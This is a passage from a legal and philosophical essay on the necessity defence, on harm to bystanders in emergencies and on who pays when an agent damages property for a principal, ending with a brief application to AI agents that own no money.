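Suppose instead that the courier is late because he took on another job that morning, or that he planned all along to cross the barley if the traffic was bad. If only the booking is at stake, his case is even weaker, because he can hardly call the delay an emergency when his own plan was likely to cause it. If the patient's life is at stake, he should still cross the field, since the patient did nothing wrong, but he has no good answer if the farmer complains about his planning.

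Sometimes the principal is at fault, for example because he sent the medicine out too late without telling the courier. The courier may then cross the field, and the farmer should seek payment from the principal, as with an overloaded barge in Mouse's Case. Otherwise a principal could create an emergency, send an innocent agent to deal with it and leave the farmer with the loss.

An agent will be tempted to find emergencies where there are none. James Fitzjames Stephen included a necessity defence in his draft English criminal code of 1878 but had changed his mind by 1883. Berger quotes his fear that people "would be too ready to avail themselves of exceptions". This is a reason to state the conditions strictly and to require an agent to check them before acting, if there is time.

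### Does the defence force the owner to help?

Vera Bergelson, who writes on criminal law, raises an objection on behalf of the cabin owner. If necessity justifies climbers in sheltering there from a snowstorm and eating the food, the owner may not use force to stop them. English and American law impose no general duty to rescue strangers, yet the defence seems to impose one indirectly by making a bystander give up his property for the climbers' benefit.

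Under section 3.06 of the Model Penal Code, an owner may not use force to remove a trespasser if he knows that this will expose the trespasser to a substantial danger of serious injury. If the owner tries anyway, section 3.04 appears to let the trespasser fight back to save his own life.

One could reply that the owner has no duty to rescue the climbers, because he only has to leave them alone. He need not search for them in the snow or cook for them. This is a good answer when they only want shelter, as Ploof did, but it is less convincing when they also want food. An owner who has to let strangers eat his winter supplies is contributing quite a lot to their rescue.

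Treating necessity as an excuse might avoid the difficulty, but it would leave the owner free to push freezing people back out into the snow. On this view, the climbers act wrongly and the law merely declines to punish them, so the owner could keep his right to resist and would have no duty to help. Few people would accept his forcing the climbers out, which is close to what Putnam's caretaker did to the Ploofs.

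It seems better to admit that the owner has a duty to help, and to keep that duty narrow. Some writers base necessity on the solidarity that human beings owe one another. A defender of the general rule that there is no duty to rescue may ask why the law should require more of a cabin owner than of a passer-by who could throw a drowning man a rope. Perhaps the law requires too little of the passer-by. The climbers also have to pay the owner back for the food, so his duty is closer to lending than to giving.

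Solidarity is a strong reason for an owner to give up food when people would otherwise die. It is a weaker reason for a landowner to lose his heather to save someone else's shooting, and it gives the farmer no reason to sacrifice his barley for a trade fair booking. If the courier crosses the field anyway, he makes the farmer help a business the farmer has no part in.

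## Harm to a bystander's body: Dudley and Stephens and Laidlaw v. Sage

Courts that let people damage property in an emergency have been far less willing to let them injure or kill someone who did not cause the danger. The best-known English case concerns the yacht Mignonette, which left Essex for Sydney in May 1884. According to City Tech OpenLab's *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens* (2021), a huge wave sank her on 5 July, 1,600 miles off the Cape of Good Hope. Tom Dudley, the captain, escaped in an open dinghy with Edwin Stephens, the mate; Edmund Brooks, a crewman; and Richard Parker, the ship's boy. They lived for ten days on two tins of turnips, parts of a turtle and some rainwater. On 25 July Dudley and Stephens killed Parker, who was 17 and very weak, and the three men ate his body.

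A jury found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten Parker, and that he was likely to have died before them anyway. The jurors left it to the judges to decide whether the killing was murder. In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, five judges of the Queen's Bench Division held unanimously that it was.

Lord Coleridge, who gave the judgment, found that when older writers on criminal law allowed killing from necessity, they nearly always meant self-defence against violence. Sir Matthew Hale imagined an attacker who will spare his victim only if the victim kills an innocent bystander. Hale thought the victim should die rather than do it, although he may kill the attacker. Hale also denied that hunger justified theft, and Coleridge asked what Hale would have said about murder. That argument would carry less weight in the United States, where the *Restatement* lets the hiker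 eat the cabin owner's food.

Francis Bacon had described a shipwrecked man clinging to a plank and another man who pushes him off to save himself. Bacon called this justifiable but cited no authority. Coleridge refused to follow Bacon if he meant that a man may save his own life by killing "an innocent and unoffending neighbour".

Coleridge also argued that killing Parker was pointless, because a ship might have found the men the next day or might never have come. This is a poor argument because a ship might also have come several days later, in time to save men who had eaten but too late for men who had not. The jury's findings imply that something like this happened.

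Coleridge's argument was stronger when he asked who was to judge such a necessity, and how anyone could measure the comparative value of lives. The men who decided that somebody had to die were the ones who would benefit, and they chose the youngest and weakest person in the boat. He also pointed out that killing Parker was no more necessary than killing one of the men.

Parker was not fully a bystander, because he had joined the voyage and was in the same danger as everyone else. But a merchant whose cargo the master jettisons recovers most of its value under general average, whereas nobody could compensate Parker. Coleridge also noted that in a shipwreck, a captain's duty to his crew and a crew's duty to its passengers may require them to give up their own lives, so Dudley's authority over the boy counted against him.

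Coleridge wrote that judges often have to set standards they could not meet themselves, and he left any mercy to the Crown. e-lawresources' *R v Dudley and Stephens* reports that the Crown pardoned the two men after they were sentenced to death, and that they served six months in prison.

### Drawing lots

A lottery would at least have given Parker the same chance as the men. The question of drawing lots had already come up in the United States after the William Brown struck ice off Newfoundland in 1841. *Slaughter of the Innocents* (Lyons, 2013) describes how the first mate, eight other crew members and 33 passengers got away in a leaking longboat. When the sea rose the following night, the crew began throwing passengers overboard without consulting them or drawing lots. Francis Askin offered a crewman named Alexander Holmes five sovereigns to let him live until morning, when he would draw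 lots with the others if no help had come, but Holmes threw him overboard. Sixteen passengers died, two of them after the danger had passed. A ship then rescued the rest, including all nine crew members.

An American court convicted Holmes of manslaughter. Coleridge agreed with the result but thought it strange that the court had wanted the people in the boat to choose the victims by ballot.

Drawing lots would have stopped the crew from choosing to spare themselves. But a man who loses may change his mind, and it is hard to believe that his agreement to the draw would entitle the others to hold him down and kill him. Cohan (2006), in *Homicide by Necessity*, notes that consent is no defence to intentional killing at common law. The law here is stricter than the consent-only rule, which would allow any burden the person had accepted.

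### A financier and a clerk

On 4 December 1891, Norcross came to the New York office of Russell Sage, a wealthy financier. He told Sage in a typed letter that his bag held ten pounds of dynamite and that he would drop it unless Sage gave him $1,200,000. Sage stalled. William Laidlaw, a clerk who had come with a message, was waiting in the same room. Laidlaw said that Sage put a hand on his shoulder, took his hand and gently moved him about the width of his body, so that he stood between Sage and Norcross. The bomb then exploded, killing Norcross and one of Sage's clerks and severely injuring Laidlaw. Sage denied touching Laidlaw before the explosion.

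Laidlaw's claim went through four trials. The first judge dismissed it, but in 1893 the New York Supreme Court, sitting as an intermediate appeal court, revived it in *Laidlaw v. Sage*. The court held that if Sage had deliberately used Laidlaw as a shield, he had wronged him and would have to prove that Laidlaw would have been hurt just as badly where he first stood. Laidlaw won the second trial, but Sage appealed successfully because the judge had refused to tell the jurors that Sage was not liable for an involuntary movement caused by a sudden, irresistible impulse. The third jury could not agree. Laidlaw won the fourth trial, but in 1899 the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, reversed that verdict too, in a decision also named *Laidlaw v. Sage*.

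The Court of Appeals thought Laidlaw's evidence was too weak to put before a jury. The explosion had damaged his memory, and he had testified earlier that Sage used no force on him. Fragments had also struck the front of Sage's body, which is hard to explain if Laidlaw was standing in front of him. Laidlaw also had not shown that Sage had made his injuries worse by moving him. The court added that the explosion was the proximate cause of Laidlaw's injuries, meaning the cause the law holds responsible, and that Sage had nothing to do with the explosion.

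The objections to the evidence are persuasive, but the last point is not. Sage did not cause the explosion, but the crew of the Reynolds did not cause the storm at Duluth either, and their employer still had to pay for the damage to the dock they used to save the ship. If Sage had pulled Laidlaw into the path of a blast that would otherwise have missed him, it would be odd to hold only Norcross responsible.

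The two appeal courts also disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof. Nobody could know what the explosion would have done to Laidlaw if he had stood 15 inches to the right, so whichever man had to prove it was likely to lose. The 1893 approach, which put the burden on Sage, seems fairer, provided that Laidlaw first proves that Sage used him deliberately. A person who chooses to expose someone else to danger has created the uncertainty and should not benefit from it.

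The Court of Appeals quoted a textbook rule that the law presumes an act done under pressing danger to be involuntary, but it did not hold that Sage was entitled to use Laidlaw as a shield. The rule makes sense for someone who jumps back from a bomb and knocks another person over. But the textbook also traced the rule to a principle that when one of two men must suffer, each may do the best he can for himself. Dudley and Stephens could have relied on that principle, but the English judges would have rejected it.

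An agent will rarely have the excuse of panic. Suppose Sage had a bodyguard who pulled Laidlaw in front of Sage. If the bodyguard had time to look around the room for something to put between his employer and the bomb, he chose to use Laidlaw, and did so for someone else's benefit.

### The unwilling rescuer

Weinrib's *The Case for a Duty to Rescue* (1980) attributes the common law's lack of a general duty to rescue to a distinction between inflicting harm and failing to prevent it. The law makes exceptions for people in a special relationship. If Laidlaw had realised what was in the bag, he could legally have walked out and left Sage to deal with Norcross.

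In *Trolley Problems, Private Necessity, and the Duty to Rescue*, Heymann (2023) sees the same conflict with private necessity that Bergelson saw in the cabin case, and describes the property owner as an unwilling rescuer. Heymann finds the conflict even sharper when the rescue uses someone's body, as it did in Laidlaw's account.

The cabin owner lost only things that money could replace. Hardly anyone would expect a clerk to step in front of ten pounds of dynamite to protect a man he was delivering a message to. If Laidlaw had no duty, even a moral one, to do that, Sage had no right to put him there.

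But harm to the body is not always worse than harm to property. If Sage had pushed Laidlaw aside to get out the door, Laidlaw might have been bruised, and most people would rather be bruised than lose their furniture. A sensible rule has to allow for minor contact of this kind.

### Force against a bystander in the draft *Restatement*

A 2020 draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third)* on intentional torts to persons included such a rule. The Institute's members had not yet considered the draft, so it was not the Institute's official position. Simons, who thought that Hal should take the insulin and pay for it, led the drafting as Reporter.

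Section 26 applies when someone is defending himself or another person against an attack. It defines a bystander as anyone who is not using or threatening force. The rules are as follows:

- The defender may not use deadly force against a bystander.
- He may use lesser force against a bystander only if he reasonably believes that it is immediately necessary to avoid the attack.
- He must also reasonably believe that the attacker's force is substantially greater than the force he is using on the bystander, or the force he is exposing the bystander to.
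- If he lawfully defends himself against the attacker and harms a bystander unintentionally, he is liable only if he was negligent.

The table applies the draft to Sage's office, with some invented variations.

| What Sage does | Result under section 26 |
|---|---|
| Pushes Laidlaw aside to get out of the door | Privileged, if he reasonably believes there is no other way to escape in time |
| Pulls Laidlaw between himself and the bomb | Not privileged, because he exposes Laidlaw to about as much force as he is avoiding |
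| Shoots at Norcross with reasonable care and hits Laidlaw | Not liable |
| Shoots at Norcross carelessly and hits Laidlaw | Liable for negligence |

The treatment of unintended harm follows *Morris v. Platt*, the Connecticut pistol case. It is more lenient toward the defender because he was not trying to use the bystander for anything. A duty to pay for every accident might also make people hesitate to defend themselves.

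Defender, the woman who saves herself with a bomb and breaks a bystander's arm, is harder to classify. She directs the force at the attacker, so the rules on deliberate force against a bystander may not cover her. But she knows that the bomb will break the bystander's arm, which may make the injury legally intentional. If the deliberate-force rules apply, she has no privilege because a bomb is deadly force, whereas she may owe nothing under the negligence rule.

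The text of section 26 imposes no duty to pay for an injury that the privilege covers. If that is the whole rule, Laidlaw would bear the cost of an injury from a lawful push, although a landowner can recover for a broken fence under section 197. One explanation is that a bystander hurt in someone else's self-defence can sue the attacker, while the owner of a fence broken in a storm has nobody else to sue. That option would have been of little use to Laidlaw, because the attacker, Norcross, was dead.

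Section 44 of the draft applies the same limits to people making an arrest or preventing a crime. An officer who deliberately uses force on a bystander needs the privilege in section 26, so he cannot knock down a pedestrian merely to catch a shoplifter who is threatening nobody. If he unintentionally harms a bystander during a lawful arrest, he is liable only if he was negligent. Australia's High Court cited both sections in a 2020 case about tear gas.

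### Killing one person to save several

The draft's ban on deadly force has no exception for saving a larger number of people. The Institute's earlier Model Penal Code is more permissive. Section 3.02 does not exclude homicide, and Lyons quotes the official commentary's view that it is "ethically preferable to take one innocent life than to have many ...". According to Christie, the commentary also refers to *Vincent* on this point, although that case involved only $500 of damage to a dock.

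Hoffheimer finds in *Codifying Necessity* that the US federal government and most states have refused to enact a general necessity defence in any form, and that the states with one have restricted it significantly. Kentucky's statute, which Cohan quotes, excludes intentional homicide, and Missouri's excludes murder.

The law treats careless killing differently. In *People v. Maher*, a 1992 New York case that Cohan describes, a driver who thought another motorist was reaching for a weapon sped away and killed a pedestrian. New York's highest court held that the jury should have considered whether necessity justified his speeding. Like section 26, the decision distinguishes harming a bystander while escaping from harming one in order to escape.

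Christie rejects the commentary's position completely. In his view, nobody acting in a private capacity may ever intentionally kill an innocent person to save others, no matter how many. This leaves open what a government may do.

In Germany, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) denied that power to the government as well. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German legislators had authorised the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone intended to use it to kill people. The court held that the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons this way, and that the law violated the right to life and human dignity insofar as it affected innocent people on board. DW's *Court Scraps Law on Shooting Down Hijacked Planes* quotes the court's president, Hans-Jürgen Papier, who called the protection of dignity "strict". The dignity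 objection would not apply if only the hijackers were on board.

The case for shooting down the aircraft is strongest when the passengers are certain to die within minutes and thousands of people on the ground could be saved. But the person giving the order may not know this. The aircraft may only have a faulty radio, or the passengers may be about to overpower the hijackers. Coleridge's question about who is to judge the necessity applies here too, although a minister on the ground would not be saving his own life. Uncertainty cannot fully explain the German ruling, however, because the ruling does not depend on how sure the minister is.

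Lyons proposes a middle position based on the principle of double effect. The principle sometimes permits causing a death that one foresees but does not intend, but it never permits intentionally killing an innocent person. Dudley would have no defence, because he intentionally killed Parker to eat his body.

The longboat case shows how hard the distinction can be to apply. Holmes could have said that he only wanted Askin's weight out of the boat and would have been delighted if Askin had floated. Most people would still say that Holmes killed him intentionally. An agent with a strong reason to act could describe many killings the same way, so he cannot safely use double effect to judge his own conduct.

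### The trolley

The philosopher Philippa Foot devised the best-known example of killing one person to save several, and Judith Thomson developed it. A runaway trolley is about to kill five men on the track. Bloggs, a passer-by, can turn it onto a spur, where it will kill one man. Thomson concluded that Bloggs may throw the switch but does not have to. Cohan reports that railway officials in Los Angeles County made a similar decision in 2003. They diverted a runaway freight train onto a side track to keep it from reaching the city centre, knowing that it would probably derail.

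Many people who would let Bloggs throw the switch would still convict Dudley, though both men save more lives than they take. One difference is whether the victim's presence helps save the others. Bloggs could have saved the five just as well if the man on the spur had stayed at home, but Dudley and the other survivors lived by eating Parker, and without him they would have had to eat one of themselves.

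Heymann describes the man on the spur as an involuntary rescuer of the other five. That seems slightly wrong, because diverting the trolley would save them even if he weren't there. The description fits Parker, and Laidlaw if his story was true. Although the difference may matter little to the victim, using someone's body to carry out a rescue seems worse than sending a danger towards him.

### The attacker's arm or the bystander's finger

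Necessity cases often involve no attacker. When there is one, the defender may have to choose between hurting him and hurting a bystander. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan imagines a woman whom somebody is culpably trying to kill. She can stop him either by breaking his arm or by a method that leaves him unhurt but breaks an innocent bystander's finger. Both methods are certain to work. The traditional necessity test would require her to break the finger because that does less harm, but McMahan thinks she plainly should break the arm.

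McMahan's reason is that the attacker is liable to the harm. Because of his attempt to kill his victim, breaking his arm does not wrong him. Since somebody will be hurt, it is fairer that it be the person who created the situation than someone who had no part in it. The bystander has done nothing to lose her claim not to have her finger broken. Breaking it could be justified only as the lesser evil, and McMahan requires such a harm to be substantially less than the harm it prevents.

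In another of his examples, ten attackers are about to kill 100 innocent people. A third party can kill all ten attackers, with a 99 per cent chance of saving all 100. Or he can kill one attacker, which is certain to save them but will also kill two bystanders. The table is based on the assumption that all 100 victims die if the first plan fails.

| Plan | Attackers killed | Bystanders killed | Expected deaths among the 100 | Total |
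|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill all ten attackers | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Kill one attacker and two bystanders | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

McMahan favours killing the ten attackers, although the expected death toll is almost four times as high. One could reach the same answer by counting only innocent deaths, since killing the attackers results in one rather than two.

But he thinks harm to attackers still counts. If the woman must either kill her attacker or give a bystander a painful bruise, McMahan thinks she should bruise the bystander. He suggests asking whether the larger harm would be a proportionate way to avoid the smaller one. Killing even a would-be murderer to prevent a bruise would be disproportionate.

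Discounting harm to a culpable attacker can produce both answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bruise is 0.5 units of harm, a broken finger 2, a broken arm 10 and a death 1,000, and that harm to the attacker counts for a tenth. Breaking his arm then counts as 1, less than breaking the bystander's finger, while killing him counts as 100, far more than bruising her. McMahan does not give a figure, and the right discount would presumably depend on how much the attacker was to blame.

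### What is left of the net-benefit rule

The net-benefit rule gives the wrong answer about the arm and the finger because it adds up harm regardless of who is responsible for the danger. It would also probably have permitted killing Parker, since three men lived and he was likely to die soon anyway. It might even have permitted Sage's use of Laidlaw as a shield if Sage's life had been worth more to other people than Laidlaw's.

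A defender of the rule could add the discount for attackers. That would resolve the finger case but would not protect Parker, because no one in the dinghy was an attacker. Requiring the gain to be much larger than the loss, as the German criminal code does, might not protect him either, since three lives might far outweigh the last few days of one. Only something like the draft *Restatement*'s ban on deadly force clearly protects him.

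Under a complete ban, Bloggs would have to let the trolley kill five people, which is hard to accept if the facts are exactly as Thomson states them. In practice, an agent will rarely know that five people are certain to die, that he has only one way to save them, and that it will work. He is more likely to be mistaken about one of these, or to have convinced himself of it because his principal is among the five. The ban is therefore easier to defend as a rule for agents than as a complete account of what morality permits.

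The necessity-and-pay rule also needs revising. It requires an agent to use the least harmful means, which taken literally would have him break a bystander's finger rather than injure the person responsible for the danger more seriously. The rule should require him to direct the harm at whoever is responsible where he can, unless that would be grossly disproportionate.

Sometimes the principal is responsible for the danger. Suppose an employer carelessly starts a fire, and his employee can either let it destroy $1,000 worth of the employer's stock or stop it by destroying $800 worth of a neighbour's fence. The employer is not a murderer, but he caused the danger and the neighbour did not, so the employee should let the stock burn, even though his job is to protect it.

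## A rescuer who tramples a flower bed: who pays when one person acts for another

A passer-by sees a man drowning in a pond and could easily pull him out, but only by running across someone else's flower bed. In *A Duty to Rescue and Its Cost*, Wójtowicz, Dominiak and Wysocki (2024) ask who should pay for the flowers.

The hiker in the blizzard burned the cabin owner's chairs to stay alive, so he both did the damage and benefited from it, and any payment the owner deserved would come from him. At the pond, the passer-by tramples the flower bed and the drowning man benefits. The passer-by should pay if the owner deserves payment because someone infringed his right, but the drowning man should pay if the reason is that someone gained at the owner's expense.

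### Three candidates

Wójtowicz and colleagues assume that the passer-by has a duty to rescue the man. They think that whether the passer-by, the rescued man or the owner should pay depends on what happens to the owner's property right in an emergency.

Some libertarians hold that property rights are stronger than any duty to rescue. On this view, the owner may use force to keep the passer-by off the flowers, and the passer-by deserves punishment if he gets through. The libertarian Walter Block says he would sympathize with a father who stole bread for his starving child, but that the law should still punish him. Wójtowicz and colleagues reject this view. They note that nearly all the philosophers and judges they consult think property must give way in an emergency, and they think the best explanation for this agreement is that the shared belief is true.

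An older tradition goes to the opposite extreme. Thomas Aquinas thought that all things are common property in cases of need. On this view, the owner has no right to keep the passer-by out while the man is drowning, so the passer-by infringes no right and owes no damages. Hugo Grotius, a seventeenth-century jurist, accepted the right of necessity but still expected people to make restitution afterwards. Samuel Pufendorf objected that nobody owes restitution for taking what he had a right to take, and Wójtowicz and colleagues agree.

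Even on this view, they think, the rescued man owes the owner something, because he benefited from the owner's loss. He should say he is sorry about the flowers, and perhaps offer to help restore the bed, with money if necessary. But they think it would be quite wrong for the owner to send him a bill, so the owner would bear the cost himself.

Wójtowicz and colleagues prefer a position between these extremes. The duty to rescue is stronger than the owner's right, so the passer-by should cross the bed and the owner may not stop him. But the owner still has that right, and the passer-by must pay for the flowers to make up for infringing it. The rescued man owes the owner an expression of sorrow and an offer of help. He owes the passer-by gratitude, and perhaps more, because the passer-by saved his life and paid for the flowers.

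### Would the rescuer pay for his own flowers?

Their main argument comes from the law professor Richard Epstein's discussion of *Vincent*. If one company had owned both the ship and the dock, it would have compared the possible losses, chosen which property to sacrifice and borne the cost. Epstein saw no reason why the company should escape that cost just because someone else owned the dock. Wójtowicz and colleagues apply this to the pond. If the passer-by had trampled his own flowers, he would have borne the loss, so he should not be able to shift it to a stranger.

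Epstein's argument is good against a shipowner who saved his ship by damaging a dock, but it is weaker against the passer-by, who saved nothing of his own. It also works just as well against the drowning man. Wójtowicz and colleagues accept that if the flower bed had been his, he would have had no complaint about the trampling, so he would have borne the loss. By Epstein's reasoning, he should not escape that loss just because the flowers belonged to someone else. The argument is a reason not to leave the cost with the owner, but it doesn't settle whether the passer-by or the drowning man should pay.

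In *Vincent*, the crew held the Reynolds against the dock, and Justice O'Brien made the shipowner pay. The dock owners had not sued the master or the crew, so O'Brien did not have to decide whether those men owed anything. Wójtowicz and colleagues also count the case in favour of their view, but it is closer to charging the rescued man than the rescuer, because the shipowner paid for what his agents did to save his property.

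The same problem affects another of their examples. A pilot fighting in a just war bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill 60 non-combatants in a nearby hospital. Wójtowicz and colleagues think the victims' heirs have a right to compensation even if the attack is permissible, and they take this as evidence that the victims' own rights remained in force. Many people would agree that compensation is owed, but few would expect the pilot to pay. He was fighting for his country, so his government should pay.

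Charging the rescuer may also weaken the duty to rescue. Wójtowicz and colleagues assume that the flowers are cheap enough for the passer-by to have that duty even if he must pay for them. This would be much less obvious if the bed held $20,000 worth of rare orchids. It would be strange if a drowning man's claim to be rescued depended on what was planted next to the pond. If the rescued man pays, the passer-by can go to help him without first considering what the flowers cost.

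They still feel that the owner should not bill the rescued man. Doing so might well be graceless, especially right after the rescue, but billing the person who went into the water to save him seems worse.

### Defending someone else

Bazargan-Forward considers a similar case involving an attack. In an earlier case, Defender threw a bomb to save herself. Here she throws one to save another person, Victim, from being shot. The bomb again kills the attacker and breaks a bystander's arm, but this time Defender shifts harm to the bystander from Victim rather than from herself. Bazargan-Forward therefore does not claim that Defender owes anything, and holds that Victim must pay if Victim consented to the defence.

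This seems fairer than charging the rescuer, but the condition about consent is a problem because a drowning man may be unconscious. If he owes nothing without actual consent, then whether he pays for the flowers depends on whether he was awake enough to nod. It might be enough that he would have consented if he could. Refusal is a better reason to excuse someone from paying. If Victim would rather risk the bullet than have a stranger hurt, and says so, it would be unfair to charge Victim for the bomb.

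Bazargan-Forward leaves open who owes what when Defender responds to a request for help. Defender might then be acting on Victim's behalf, or the two might be acting together, so an answer would require a theory of joint action, of complicity and of the duties people have when they act for others. The account therefore doesn't cover most agents, since an employee usually acts because his employer has asked him to, or the drowning man if he shouts for help.

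A request seems to strengthen the case for making Victim pay, because a person who asks for help starts the plan rather than just consenting to someone else's. It is less clear whether the request relieves Defender of responsibility. When two people damage something together, we often hold both responsible. The bystander with the broken arm might reasonably want to be paid first and have Victim and Defender settle their shares later.

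### Two *Restatements* and two German codes

In the United States, the first *Restatement* (1934) required a person who damaged property to protect his own interests to pay for it. Christie points out that it expressly took no position on someone who acted for a third party. The second *Restatement* filled the gap in 1965 by making that person liable too, so the passer-by would have to pay for the flowers. Christie would not make him pay, but only because he thinks nobody should have to pay for property destroyed to save a life.

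Section 904 of the German Civil Code entitles the owner to compensation but, in the translation Christie quotes, does not specify who must pay. German lawyers disagree about whether the person who acted or the person who benefited is liable. The hiker was both, so he would owe the money either way, but the passer-by would owe it only if the person who acted is liable. Christie also finds it unclear whether the owner can claim compensation at all when the danger was to someone's life.

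The dispute is more serious when an employee acted for an employer. *Außervertragliches Haftungsrecht*, a German teaching text on liability outside contract, explains that a principal is liable for harm done by a helper only if the principal was at fault, which the law presumes if the helper acted unlawfully. An employee who meets the conditions of section 904 has not acted unlawfully, so the presumption does not seem to help the owner of the damaged property. If only the employee owes money under section 904 and he has none, the owner may get nothing, even if a wealthy employer has kept everything the employee saved. This is a strong reason to let the owner claim from the beneficiary.

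Section 355 of the former East Germany's civil code specified who had to pay. People could use or damage someone else's belongings, land or buildings to avert an immediate danger to life, health or substantial property, as long as the threatened harm outweighed the damage. The owner first had to seek compensation from whoever was responsible for the danger. If that failed, he could claim from the person in whose interest the rescuer had acted. A rescuer who had neither caused the danger nor acted in his own interest therefore owed nothing.

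Suppose someone took a stranger's car to get a badly injured cyclist to hospital, and damaged it on the way. If a careless motorist had caused the injury, the motorist would pay for the car. If the motorist had no money, or if nobody was to blame, the cyclist would pay. The car's owner would keep his claim even if he had agreed to the use of the car. If his agreement amounted to taking part in the rescue, he might also be able to claim from the state insurer.

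Bazargan-Forward puts the attacker and Victim in the same order. At the pond, anyone who had pushed the man in would pay first. If the man had waded in drunk, he would have little ground to object to paying, because he would be both the person responsible for the danger and the person rescued. The disadvantage of this order is delay, since an owner who must first pursue the person who caused the danger may spend months discovering that this person has no money.

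### Getting the money back

The person who pays the owner need not bear the loss in the end. An agent who properly spends money on his principal's business can usually recover it from the principal. German law gives this right to people who have accepted a task, and to some who step in without being asked. For example, a neighbour who covers an absent owner's damaged roof before bad weather can recover the cost of the nails and wood. American agency law similarly lets an agent recover some losses that the principal should in fairness bear.

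Payment for justified damage fits this rule well. If an employee damages a neighbour's property to save his employer's, compensating the neighbour is part of the cost of the rescue, like fuel for a fire pump. The employee's claim to reimbursement is weaker if he disobeyed an instruction or did more damage than the emergency required, because he would then be asking the employer to pay for his own mistake.

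The passer-by's position is less certain because nobody hired him. According to the American *Restatement of Restitution*, which Christie quotes, a person who confers a benefit without being asked usually cannot charge for it. There is an exception for action necessary to protect the interests of the other person or a third person.

Christie also discusses *Depue v. Flatau*, a 1907 Minnesota case. A cattle and fur buyer became ill after dinner at a farmer's house and asked to stay the night. The farmer refused, helped him to his buggy and pointed him towards a town seven miles away. The next morning the man was lying by the road, nearly frozen to death. Christie thinks that if the farmer had paid for medicine instead, he could have recovered the cost, though probably not a charge for letting a sick man stay indoors on a cold night. Paying for the flowers seems more like paying for the medicine,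 since the passer-by would be asking for money he had spent.

The passer-by may be able to pay the owner and then recover the money from the rescued man. Wójtowicz and colleagues could accept this result with little change to their view. They already say that the rescued man owes the passer-by more because the passer-by paid for the flowers, and the obvious way to settle that debt is to refund the money.

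When two people each owe the whole amount, German law lets the creditor collect it from either of them, but only once. The two then settle up between themselves. *Außervertragliches Haftungsrecht* explains that either person's final share can be anything from nothing to the full amount. In its example of a fire at Fulda cathedral, one party had a legal duty to maintain the building and another person had started the fire. The party responsible for maintenance can recover everything it pays from the person who started the fire, but he can recover nothing if he pays.

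The court in the Fulda case reached this result by treating the maintenance work as done on behalf of the person who started the fire. The teaching text describes this reasoning as hard to follow and proposes simply treating the two as joint debtors. The same approach would suit an agent and principal. The owner could collect from whichever was easier to find, and the principal would bear the cost in the end.

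### A watchman and a neighbour's shed

Lightning starts a fire, which spreads towards a warehouse holding $50,000 worth of stock. The night watchman can stop it only by pulling down a neighbour's shed, which will cost $1,000 to replace. He pulls it down and the stock survives. The neighbour could be paid in three ways:

- **The agent pays and recovers.** The neighbour can claim only from the watchman, who can then recover the money from his employer.
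- **The principal pays directly.** The neighbour can claim only from the employer.
- **Both are liable.** The neighbour can claim from either, and the watchman can recover anything he pays from the employer.

The table shows who ends up $1,000 worse off.

| Arrangement | Both have money | The watchman has none | The employer has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays and recovers | Employer | Neighbour | Watchman |
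| The principal pays directly | Employer | Employer | Neighbour |
| Both are liable | Employer | Employer | Watchman |

When the watchman and the employer both have money, the employer always bears the loss, and the arrangements differ only in the number of payments. If the watchman has no money and the neighbour can claim only from him, the neighbour gets nothing. The employer then owes nothing, because the watchman has made no payment for the employer to reimburse.

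If the watchman had only $400, he could still clear the debt by paying the neighbour in instalments of $400, $400 and $200, recovering each from the employer before paying the next. With no money, he cannot make the first payment. The law could solve this by letting him demand that the employer pay the neighbour directly, or by letting him transfer his claim against the employer to the neighbour.

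Otherwise the employer does better by hiring watchmen who own nothing. The duty to pay also loses the useful effect it had on the ship's master in the mild storm, who left the dock because staying would have cost his employer $500. If an employer never has to pay for a neighbour's shed, a watchman who cares only about the employer's money will pull down a $1,000 shed to save $600 worth of stock.

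The choice is harder when the employer has no money. If both are liable, the watchman pays $1,000 because he saved his employer's stock. If only the employer is liable, the neighbour gets no compensation for a shed that was pulled down to save that stock. The neighbour had even less to do with it than the watchman, who took the job and chose to pull down the shed. But the watchman may have been on a low wage, with no way of knowing that his employer was nearly bankrupt.

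Making both liable seems right if the agent is a security company, which can buy insurance and check whether its clients pay their debts. For an individual watchman, it might be better to make only the employer liable and require the employer to carry insurance. The neighbour would still get the money, and the watchman would not risk his savings every time he did his job properly.

### An agent that owns nothing

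An AI system has no money of its own, so it is always like the penniless watchman. A rule that makes only the agent pay would leave the neighbour with nothing. Making both the agent and the principal liable would not help much, since a claim against the system is worth nothing. If the principal cannot pay either, the neighbour bears the loss unless there is insurance or the law lets him claim from someone else, such as the company that supplied the system.

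An agent with no money to lose also lacks one ordinary reason to be careful. A watchman who might have to pay $1,000 will probably look for a hose before he pulls down the shed. The agent's rules have to make up for that missing reason. Epstein's argument about the ship and the dock suggests that the agent could ask whether it would still pull down the shed if one person owned both the shed and the warehouse, and so had to bear either loss.

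Asking what someone who owned both buildings would do only tests whether the action is proportionate. Such an owner might pull down the shed to make room for delivery lorries, and an agent who asked only that question would be following the net-benefit rule. The watchman also needs a serious and imminent danger to justify pulling down the shed, because it belongs to someone else.

The obedience rule, which leaves any liability to the principal, is partly right about who should pay, since the employer whose stock survived should usually bear the cost. But the watchman's obedience does not ensure that the employer pays. Under the second *Restatement*, the neighbour can claim from the watchman regardless of what the employer has promised. If the employer is bankrupt, leaving the liability to the employer leaves the neighbour with the loss.

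An instruction affects who should pay more than it affects what the agent may do. Suppose the employer phones the watchman and tells him to pull down the neighbour's shed. The employer can hardly deny afterwards that the watchman was acting for him, which strengthens the neighbour's claim against the employer. But if the fire is moving away from the warehouse, the call gives the watchman no right to touch the shed. If he pulls it down anyway, he commits an ordinary tort, and the employer is liable for ordering it.

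If there is time for a call, the watchman should also ask whether the employer will pay for the shed. If the employer refuses and the watchman has no money himself, he knows that the neighbour will probably bear the whole loss. He should still pull the shed down if someone is trapped in the warehouse. If only the stock is in danger, he has a good reason to leave the shed standing, and the employer has little ground to complain after refusing to pay $1,000 to save the stock.

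## Tear gas and wrecked houses: officers who harm bystanders for the public

A police officer who wrecks a house to catch an armed man is also an agent, acting for the public. The night watchman's employer should usually pay for the neighbour's shed, because the employer's stock survived. By the same reasoning, the public should pay for the house, but American courts often leave the owner to bear the loss.

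### Four detainees in their cells

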